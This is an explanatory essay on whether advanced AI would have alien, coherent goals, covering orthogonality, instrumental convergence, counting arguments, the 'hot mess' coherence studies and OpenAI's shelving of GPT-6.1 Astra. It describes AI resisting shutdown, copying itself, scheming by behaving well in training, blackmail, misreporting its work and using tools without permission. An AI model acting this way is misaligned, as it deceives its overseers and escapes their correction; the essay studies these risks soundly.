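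For this reason Yudkowsky calls "What will AIs do?" a trick question. Humans are a natural class, so a surgeon who has seen a thousand hearts knows roughly what the next one will look like. The word "AI", by contrast, groups together things that may have little in common. Even counting only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them. Each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. The same warning applies to the pessimistic claim that every superintelligence would kill us, because it is also about the whole space.

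It applies less well to commercial AI systems. Companies train these with similar methods on much of the same text, so the systems resemble one another far more than two designs from opposite ends of Yudkowsky's space of possible minds would.

People find it hard to stop imagining a human even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil in which subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many things at once, but described him dealing with one thing at a time when they retold stories about him. Another group, who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, also made it strongly human-like, though less so than the first group made God.

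Yampolskiy tried to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. He reasons that if an accurate simulation of a brain would be a mind, then we can treat every mind as a program. Every program is a string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number, so minds can be put in a list. The list is infinite, because you can copy a mind whose favourite number is 7, change the number to 8, and keep going to make new minds for ever. The 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived are a negligible part of it. Yampolskiy adds that no general procedure can decide which programs belong on the list.

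This proof shows little about how strange minds can be, because two minds that differ only in their favourite number are almost the same. The same method also produces infinitely many kind minds and infinitely many cruel ones, and the two sets are mathematically the same size. It is also impossible to give every mind on an endless list the same probability, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, when they must add up to one. The claim that most possible minds are unfriendly therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much weight each mind gets.

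### From "could" to "would"

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter also describes the giant cheesecake fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a superintelligence would do something because it could. His examples include arguments that AI will save or destroy humanity, and the argument that people will have nothing left to do because AI could eventually do every job better than they can. The argument about jobs assumes that the AI will choose to take them.

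Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in a common argument that nobody could ever build a safe superintelligence because it could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. Being able to change its motives would not give it a reason to change them. He says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers other people to stay alive.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction between ability and motive, but he thinks it is slightly anthropomorphic. He prefers to talk about where an optimizer steers the world. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Similarly, a forecaster might predict the effects of a superintelligence without being able to follow its plans, but only if the forecaster knows where it is steering the world.

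### Final goals and useful steps

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This removes one reason to expect that a superhuman AI would end up with good goals. Bostrom uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the common intuition that a truly intelligent being would realize that counting grains of sand is pointless. The character cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants.

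Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. But a machine could be very good at prediction and planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts fully. Someone can fully accept orthogonality and still expect the AI systems that companies build to be kind, since a goal can be possible without being likely.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that any sufficiently advanced AI will have certain "drives" unless its designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that plays chess. It can't play if somebody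 switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers would help it play better, so it will break into other machines and copy itself. It ends up behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though nobody gave it a goal involving people.

The robot would also protect its goal from changes, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro lists a few exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to include a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show others the change to deter attacks. The robot's behavior also depends on exactly what its goal is. If the goal is to increase the number in the memory register that records its wins, the robot can change the number directly and never play again.

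Bostrom's list is similar: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests that the AI feels an urge. People file tax returns because doing so helps with almost anything else they want, but we don't say they have a drive to do it. He also argues that even a modest goal may lead an AI to use ever more resources. An AI whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count, as long as checking doesn't set back any of its other goals.

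That condition matters because an instrumental reason can be outweighed. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of curing the nerve disease if it keeps running. If it lets people switch it off, they will repair it and try again, with a 30% chance of a cure. If it resists and fails, they will abandon the project. Resisting is then worthwhile only if it would succeed more than a third of the time, because a third of 90% is 30%. The AI would obey until it was strong enough to pass that threshold and then resist, without any change in its goal. Bostrom warns that an AI calculating the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years and turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

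### Four premises

Orthogonality is about which goals are possible, and instrumental convergence is about what follows from having them. To get from there to a prediction about real systems, the case for alien motives needs four premises:

- There is a vast number of goals that an AI could have.
- Very few of them are compatible with people staying alive and well.
- Training does not aim precisely enough to hit those few.
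- The AI pursues the goals it ends up with, and does so capably.

Few people dispute that the number of possible goals is vast. The claim that few of them are safe relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same resources. An AI that wants to count sand, for example, becomes dangerous if it tries to take everyone's land and electricity to do so. How few goals are safe therefore depends on what the AI can do and the drawbacks it would face in acting. A sand-counting AI might be safe if it could easily be caught and shut down, or if it wanted to finish by a deadline using limited resources. An AI with mostly strange goals might also care about people a little. Whether an AI would pursue its goals capably depends partly on whether it would act consistently on the same goals, which is a separate dispute.

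Yudkowsky and Soares defend a current version of the argument, focused on how imprecise training is, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". On a page accompanying the book, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences, all of which lead to a red barn. If the AI became much smarter, it might satisfy them in ways that had nothing to do with barns.

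Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training today's models on human writing makes human goals more likely, but not nearly likely enough. They write that someone who guesses at random using only real words is astronomically more likely to hit the target than someone who types random letters, but is still "astronomically out of luck". For example, suppose the target is a particular string of ten five-letter words. Typing letters at random would produce it about once in 10^71 attempts. Choosing at random from a list of 10,000 common words would produce it once in 10^40 attempts, which is about 10^31 times more likely but still hopeless.

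A language model doesn't choose its words at random. When asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", although thousands of other words are available. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, correctly, that knowing what people mean by "kindness" is different from steering toward it. But the number of possible wrong answers is still a poor guide to how often a trained system gives one.

### Evolution and ice cream

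Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, but it gave people tastes and feelings that used to have that effect, rather than the main aim of having as many offspring as possible. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and a small mismatch between what people liked and what was good for them became a large one. Contraception is another example, since it lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having offspring.

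In the analogy, developers are in the position of natural selection. An AI's helpfulness in training is like our ancestors' healthy diet, and its future ability to reshape the world is like the invention of junk food.

Critics dispute the comparison between evolution and AI training on several points. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against wanting it. Developers can place an AI in a situation that might prompt unwanted behavior and train it to act differently. Evolution also worked indirectly, through genes that shaped how a brain would learn, and it gave our ancestors no description of what was being selected for, whereas models encounter descriptions of human values throughout their training.

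*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has an aim, looks at each generation and chooses which animals to breed. This seems closer to what companies do, and it makes the outlook better, though not entirely good. People who wanted friendly dogs largely got them, but those who wanted flat-faced bulldogs also got breathing problems they had not asked for.

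In a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the psychologist Falk Lieder challenges the claim that the results of evolution were so hard to foresee, arguing that a taste for ice cream was predictable. Evolution needed a simple way of detecting progress toward an important subgoal, such as getting energy, and a sweet taste was one. Someone who knew this could expect people to like other things that set off the same detector. If Lieder is right, we might predict an AI's odd preferences by studying which signals its training rewarded. But a preference for sweeteners is easier to foresee after someone has invented them, and predicting that an AI will want the wrong thing does not correct what it wants.

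Another reply to the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a reasonable complaint about the evolution analogy. Evolution produced minds whose goals differed from what it selected for, which shows that this can happen. But it is a single case and differs from AI training in many ways, so it can't show how often this happens.

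### A thousand goals

The premises about small targets and imprecise training are easy to confuse with each other, and a toy calculation helps to separate them. Imagine that an AI could end up with any one of 1,000 goals, and that 10 of them are acceptable. If all are equally likely, the chance of an acceptable goal is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Now suppose that training makes each acceptable goal w times as likely as each of the others. The chance becomes

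P = 10w / (10w + 990).

Suppose 1% of the goals on a list are acceptable, and training is w times as likely to produce each acceptable goal as each unacceptable one. The chance that training produces an acceptable goal is 50% if w is 99 and 91% if w is 1,000, so we can't predict what training will produce from the 1% figure alone.

The length of the list still matters. If there are a million possible goals and still only 10 acceptable ones, a training process that favours each acceptable goal by a factor of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of producing one. To reach 50%, it would have to favour them by a factor of almost 100,000. A larger space therefore requires more selective training, but finding out whether training is selective enough means studying the training process rather than counting goals.

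### The parallel with overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known attack on this kind of counting. It criticizes Carlsmith's argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. On that argument, an AI that behaves well out of good motives needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve all of them. If so, there are more possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

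Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect nearly every neural network to overfit. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Only fairly specific rules work on new examples, whereas an overfitted network can do anything on them, so there are far more ways to overfit.

They illustrate this with an experiment that taught a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

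19,999^100,000,000,

which has about 430 million digits. The network trained on just 992 sums. The number of assignments that get all 992 right still has about 430 million digits, and virtually all of them are useless on other sums. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Making a network wider allows it to represent even more bad rules, but wider networks usually do better.

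Networks can represent the bad rules, as Belrose and Pope show with work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. Many had adjustable numbers close to those of good networks. Ordinary training passed among the bad networks and arrived at one that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples.

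The mistake, according to Belrose and Pope, is relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A May 2026 essay, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates the problem with a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we pick the line's two ends at random, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2. If we pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle, it is 1/4. Choosing a line "at random" has no single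 meaning until we know the method, and the same is true of choosing an AI's goals at random.

Carlsmith notes that some people picture an AI as an engine for achieving goals, with a separate slot for the goal. Belrose and Pope object that training is unlikely to produce anything so flexible, because a system that can pursue every possible goal wastes effort on information it doesn't need. They see a goal mainly as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. To illustrate this, they borrow a puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is trying to catch flies or small black dots. They think the question has no precise answer and doesn't need one, as long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

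A frog that snaps at small dark dots will catch flies as long as the dots it sees are usually flies. In a room full of black beads, the difference between pursuing dots and pursuing flies would matter a great deal to the frog. People who fear that AI will have alien motives are worried about this kind of unfamiliar situation.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much more confident than their main argument justifies. If counting arguments are worthless, they give us no reason either to expect schemers or to rule them out. An estimate as low as 0.1% requires evidence that training works against scheming. Belrose and Pope offer some, but only briefly. For example, they say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly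 when it notices that it could escape.

### What survives of the counting argument

Carlsmith had already offered a weaker version, the hazy counting argument, which he finds more convincing. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still score well in training, so scheming deserves to be taken seriously unless there is some reason training would avoid them all. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that someone could have said the same about overfitting and would have been wrong. But researchers know that networks generalize because they have tested many of them on new examples, and nobody has been able to test a superintelligence in situations where scheming would advance its goals.

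Other replies, in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, reject the parallel with overfitting. Many settings of a network's numbers can produce the same behaviour, and simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings instead of rules therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. One commenter argues that the same method still predicts bad goals, since there are many simple goals and "helpfulness" is only one of them.

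A critic in the same discussion asks what the counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess at its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%, because the evidence so strongly favours a few guesses. The critic also cites an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where the coin the player had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The AI learned to run right and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. When they put the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though countless bizarre rules would also have fitted those games.

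The reply is that the game-playing AI was too simple to deceive anyone. An AI that understood its situation could have any goal and still give the right answers in training, because that would be the best way to keep its goal from being changed. All 1,000 goals in the toy case would then produce the same behaviour, so training could not select among them, and the chance of an acceptable goal would be the same as before training. This is a serious possibility, but it requires the AI to have a lasting goal, and the ability to protect it by deception, before training has given it a better one. The commenter who makes this point agrees that counting possible goals provides negligible evidence if such scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

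The May 2026 essay takes a position between the two sides. Its author suggests in the comments that hardly any of the DNA strings that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet evolution readily produces clever animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces concern for human life as reliably as evolution produces legs. The author accepts that counting possibilities gives some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further the count is from how developers actually train AI.

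### Training that rewards looking good

Even very selective training can select for the wrong thing. Scott Alexander, in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, describes a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". The parents punish only the thefts they discover, so both lessons fit the punishments equally well. Most children come to dislike stealing itself, and that dislike grows into a sense of ethics, while a few learn only to avoid getting caught.

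People who rate an AI's answers are in the same position as the parents. They reward what looks honest and helpful, which includes some answers that are neither. Suppose that, of the 990 unacceptable goals in the toy case, 90 lead to behaviour that the raters can't distinguish from the behaviour they want. Training makes these 90 and the 10 acceptable goals each 1,000 times as likely as any of the remaining 900. The combined chance of those 900 falls below 1%, but the chance of an acceptable goal is still only about 10%, because 90 of the 100 favoured goals are unacceptable.

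To make the odds roughly even, training would have to favour each acceptable goal nine times as strongly as each imitation. Better checking could do that, for example by having raters look up an AI's sources or test whether it behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching. The real proportions are unknown and might be far better than nine to one, since a network may learn honesty more easily than a convincing imitation, which requires keeping track of both the truth and the false story. Most children do learn not to steal, but unlike an AI, they start with human brains.

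Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, agree that current models are helpful to most people most of the time. But an AI would behave this way in ordinary use whether it deeply wanted to help or had odd preferences that happened to coincide with helping. They therefore look at unusual cases, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Such cases show that training has missed something, but not whether the model has a settled alien goal, a bad habit that appears under pressure, or a human-like fault learned from stories about blackmailers.

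## Whether more capable systems act more like single-minded optimizers

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei criticizes people who think that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power. He writes that they assume models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose whatever actions best achieve it. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. Models pick up human-like motives from human writing, and they can also learn in training how to go about a task instead of having to work out the means themselves.

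Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of things an AI wants is irrelevant. According to Yudkowsky, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would have the same effect on the world as one that wanted only paperclips. He explains that people talk about an AI with a single goal only because the mechanics are easier to follow.

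### Paperclips, staples and clocks

Suppose an AI gets two points for every paperclip and nothing for anything else. If a paperclip takes a gram of steel, a tonne of steel is worth two million points to the AI, and two tonnes are worth four million.

Yudkowsky's example of an AI with several goals has a utility function that begins

U = 2p + 3s + 1000c,

where p, s and c are the expected numbers of paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks. Suppose a staple also takes a gram of steel and a clock takes a tonne. A tonne of steel is then worth two million points as paperclips, three million as staples and only 1,000 as a clock, so the AI makes nothing but staples. It values three things but acts as if it wanted one, and twice as much steel still doubles its score.

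Yudkowsky adds that the value of each thing may level off at a different rate. A simple example of diminishing returns leaves out the clocks and uses square roots, so that U = 2√p + 3√s. With 1,300 grams of steel, the AI scores highest by making 400 paperclips and 900 staples, for 130 points. With four times as much steel, it makes 1,600 paperclips and 3,600 staples, for 260 points. This AI really pursues both goals, and more steel still raises its score.

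Yudkowsky is right that adding goals does not make an AI safe. Safety depends more on what the goals are and how quickly their value levels off. If people's welfare counts for enough among them, taking steel from hospitals will lower the AI's score. If every goal has a ceiling and the AI has reached 99.9% of its maximum score, it has almost nothing to gain from seizing the steel industry, and even a 1% risk of losing everything would outweigh that gain. But every goal would need a ceiling, because a single goal whose value keeps rising would give the AI a reason to seize more.

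Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that the AI has one fixed utility function that governs everything it does. An AI that wanted paperclips on Mondays and staples on Tuesdays would make a million paperclips on Monday and melt them down on Tuesday. It would have two goals, like the AI in the square-root example, but after a year it would have achieved very little of either. It differs from that AI in coherence, the degree to which a system's actions consistently serve the same goals. Amodei's objection is much stronger as a claim about coherence than as a claim about the number of goals.

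Mowshowitz doubts that an AI has to be a pure optimizer to be dangerous. He argues that power helps with any goal it doesn't directly contradict, so an AI that tried to be virtuous or to follow moral rules would also conclude that it should become more powerful. This is plausible for an AI that wants to do good on a large scale, but less plausible for one that follows a rule such as "never use anyone's computers without permission", which forbids some of the most worrying ways to gain power, however useful they are. Mowshowitz accepts that a rule-following AI might seek power only within its rules, so the danger depends largely on whether the AI keeps following them.

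### The money pump

Some people expect AI to become more coherent as it becomes more capable because incoherence is expensive. Suppose an AI runs a laboratory that can work on one of three drugs for the nerve disease. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $10,000 each time to switch to a drug it prefers. If it starts with C, it switches to B, then to A, and then back to C, spending $30,000 to return to the same drug. It always prefers another drug to the one it is working on, so it will use up a budget of $3 million in 300 switches.

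Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function can describe the AI's preferences among the drugs, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. One of the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out such cycles, and people have devised similar traps for agents that violate the other conditions. The coherence argument is that a capable AI will stop falling into these traps, either because it notices the waste or because its developers train it not to waste money. On this argument, it will then satisfy all the conditions and behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.

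However, the AI could stop the waste with a much smaller change, by refusing to go back to any drug it has already paid to abandon. That would not give it a goal that covers everything it does.

Another objection is that almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that twitches at random is a perfect optimizer of a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other sequence. Even going round in circles can make sense if the agent cares about the journey. A tourist who pays to travel from Paris to Rome, then to Vienna and back to Paris, ends up where she started with less money, but she got the trip she paid for.

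The theorem therefore predicts very little until we say which outcomes the agent cares about. Defenders of the coherence argument can reasonably reply that developers train models to achieve particular results, such as a working program, so we have some idea which outcomes to look at. The prediction then relies on facts about training as well as the theorem.

An agent can also avoid money pumps while having incomplete preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that, between any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is often not true of people. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and a musician will usually still be torn if the hospital offers another $100 a year, whereas the extra money would decide the matter if she were exactly indifferent.

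She can avoid being exploited by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. Without this rule, she could trade the better-paid medical job for the musical one, and then trade that for the medical job without the extra $100. The rule makes her refuse the second trade, so she loses nothing. Still, no utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give music the same number as each medical job while giving the two medical jobs different numbers.

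An AI with no preference between staying on and being switched off could be safer, because it might have no reason to make even a small sacrifice to stay on. But each choice such an agent makes restricts what it will accept later, so over time it may act more and more like an ordinary optimizer. We also don't know whether training would produce or preserve this lack of preference. A capable AI could be coherent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but it doesn't have to be, so we need evidence from actual systems.

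### The hot mess survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then an AI researcher at Google, suspected that coherence falls as intelligence rises, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He observed that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves.

To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, and partly as how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

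Entities that some raters considered more intelligent tended to be considered less coherent by other raters. This was true of living creatures, organizations and AI models. At the same level of intelligence, raters thought AI models were much less coherent than living creatures.

Sohl-Dickstein regards the survey as a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. He also suggests that clever creatures may look incoherent only because people can't follow what they are doing. A crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions.

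Even if AI systems do become less coherent as they become more capable, that is not very reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein estimates how effective an agent is by multiplying its total capability by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that is 90% coherent has an effective capability of 90. If its capability rises to 1,000 while its coherence falls to 50%, its effective capability is 500, more than five times what it was. Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly recommends asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. A commenter in a later discussion imagines an orca civilization just starting out, which would be much safer living next to nematode worms than next to humans, even if the worms are more coherent.

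### Consistent errors and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

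Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and we ask three models for the dose many times.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Half 6 mg, half 14 mg | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Half 10 mg, half 14 mg | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the one that always answers 14 looks as if it could be pursuing the wrong goal.

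Hägele and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repair tasks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. All date from 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

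### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that, in all of these settings, the random share of the models' errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the result. To check, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

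*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that longer reasoning may lead to a wider range of answers whoever is doing it. A short chain of reasoning might make only one or two of the possible answers to a question look plausible, whereas a long one could justify almost any of them. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question can't rule this out, so the comparison is weak evidence that long reasoning makes a model lose track of what it is trying to do.

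Averaging several answers can also reduce randomness. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so four attempts would leave a quarter of it, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works less well for an AI that acts in the world, because it can't average actions such as sending an email. Using settings that let models reason for longer also made most models' errors slightly more consistent, perhaps because the models had more chances to catch mistakes.

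### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as random or more so, though this trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted the randomness of a model's errors better than model size did.

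Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking small steps downhill. Each network learned to predict the next step, then continued from its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to head for it reliably.

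The LessWrong user RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from this about a superintelligence with bad goals. The small networks missed the bottom because they could not reach it, not because they had a different goal. He also thinks the paper's summary is selective about the other results because it stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In most of the experiments, he says, errors stayed as consistent or became more consistent as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, errors became more consistent in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.

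A co-author of the paper replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary, which now describes an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and the randomness of its errors. That description is fair, because the experiments give no good reason to expect that larger models will become a hot mess or that size alone will turn them into consistent optimizers.

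### The trouble with measuring only errors

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how many errors the model makes. Suppose an AI runs a power grid and makes one mistake in a million decisions, each of a different kind. It does its job very well, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM asks why anyone should feel reassured by a high score on this measure.

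In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the measure, arguing that if a model's bad behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, its copies are less likely to pursue the same bad goal together or to keep pursuing it over time. That would be an advantage because all copies of a model may share the same fault.

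They also disagreed about scheming, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. The researcher said a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. But a good schemer would answer correctly in tests, so these experiments would produce no errors to analyse. The errors would appear only in situations where the AI no longer had a reason to pretend.

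Hägele and colleagues point out that a capable model could also be consistently wrong because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. The tasks in their study had clear right answers, so training and testing rewarded more or less what people wanted. A model trained on the wrong reward will get closer to achieving that target as it improves. Its random mistakes will disappear, and the remaining error will come from the developers' choice of target. The researchers therefore think their results make it more important to work on badly chosen rewards.

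### Staying on course

The strongest evidence that coherence grows with ability is the length of the tasks models can now complete. If a task has n steps, an AI gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of success is pⁿ. An AI that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete the longer task half the time, it would have to get about 99.93% of steps right, or else notice and repair its mistakes. Time horizons have grown from one hour to as much as 27 hours, so models must have become much better at avoiding or repairing mistakes over long tasks.

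Several readers of RobertM's post find it strange to suggest that more capable AI will be less coherent, when companies are working hard to make models handle longer tasks. One remarks that a country of geniuses would have to cooperate and pursue complicated goals over long periods to get anything useful done. The researcher who replied to RobertM thinks these readers confuse how often models fail with how they fail. A model may finish many more long projects than its predecessor and still be unpredictable when it fails.

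Staying on course during a task is also different from having the same goal across tasks. A builder can concentrate on one family's kitchen for six months and then on another family's bathroom. Similarly, a model has to keep pursuing the goal a user gives it, but it doesn't need a goal of its own that lasts after the task ends. This distinction is less reassuring for longer tasks, because an AI that has to run a company for ten years needs something very close to a stable ten-year goal.

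Amodei accepts that long-term coherence rises with ability, since models need it to complete longer tasks. In what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic case, models develop many strange behaviours in training, some of them focused and persistent, and some destructive. An AI might decide that it is playing a video game which it can win only by eliminating all the other players. It could cause a catastrophe this way without a general desire for power or a simple utility function. Amodei thinks the combination of intelligence, coherence and poor control is plausible enough to be a serious danger.

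Mowshowitz expects much more coherence than that. He agrees that current models are psychologically complex, but sees their complexity as a way of coping with limits on what they can do. As those limits disappear, he expects the complexity to disappear too, leaving a system that in effect acts optimally. He argues that the same thing happens to people who become advanced enough in a particular field.

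Chess fits this description fairly well. Beginners have various habits and superstitions, while the strongest players more often agree on the best move. But the rules of chess define winning the same way for every player. A surgeon who becomes excellent at her job may also lose her odd habits in the operating theatre, but she doesn't stop caring about her children or start treating the rest of her life as a means to better surgery. Greater skill can make an agent better at reaching a goal without determining which goal takes priority when its goals conflict.

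A very capable agent may also be able to tolerate some incoherence. Another reader of RobertM's post points out that making its goals consistent takes effort that the agent could spend on pursuing them as they are. If it is already far more capable than anyone who might oppose it, it may have little reason to make that effort.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in The Wall Street Journal, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that it was worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always honestly tell users what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking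 for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

The case is evidence against the hope that greater capability alone will make models more obedient. OpenAI described recurring tendencies to go too far and to misreport what had happened, which are closer to bias than to the random variation of a "hot mess".

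A model can show the same tendency across many tasks without having a stable goal, though. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and nobody checks closely how it did so, the model may learn to keep going and to report success. It could then behave this way both when it fills in a tax return and when it analyses a drug trial, without having a goal that connects the two. The aim of finishing the current task would also be enough to explain why a model seeks more tools, even though this resembles the resource-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. A model with no long-term plans could still do a great deal of damage within hours.

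A model would give better evidence of a stable goal if it worked toward the same outcome in unrelated tasks, even when this made it less successful at what its users had asked for. Researchers could also block one route to that outcome and see whether the model looked for another. The reasons Jain gave don't suggest such behaviour, but they don't rule it out either, since a model that misreports its actions might also conceal their purpose.

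## Human-like characters in systems trained on human text

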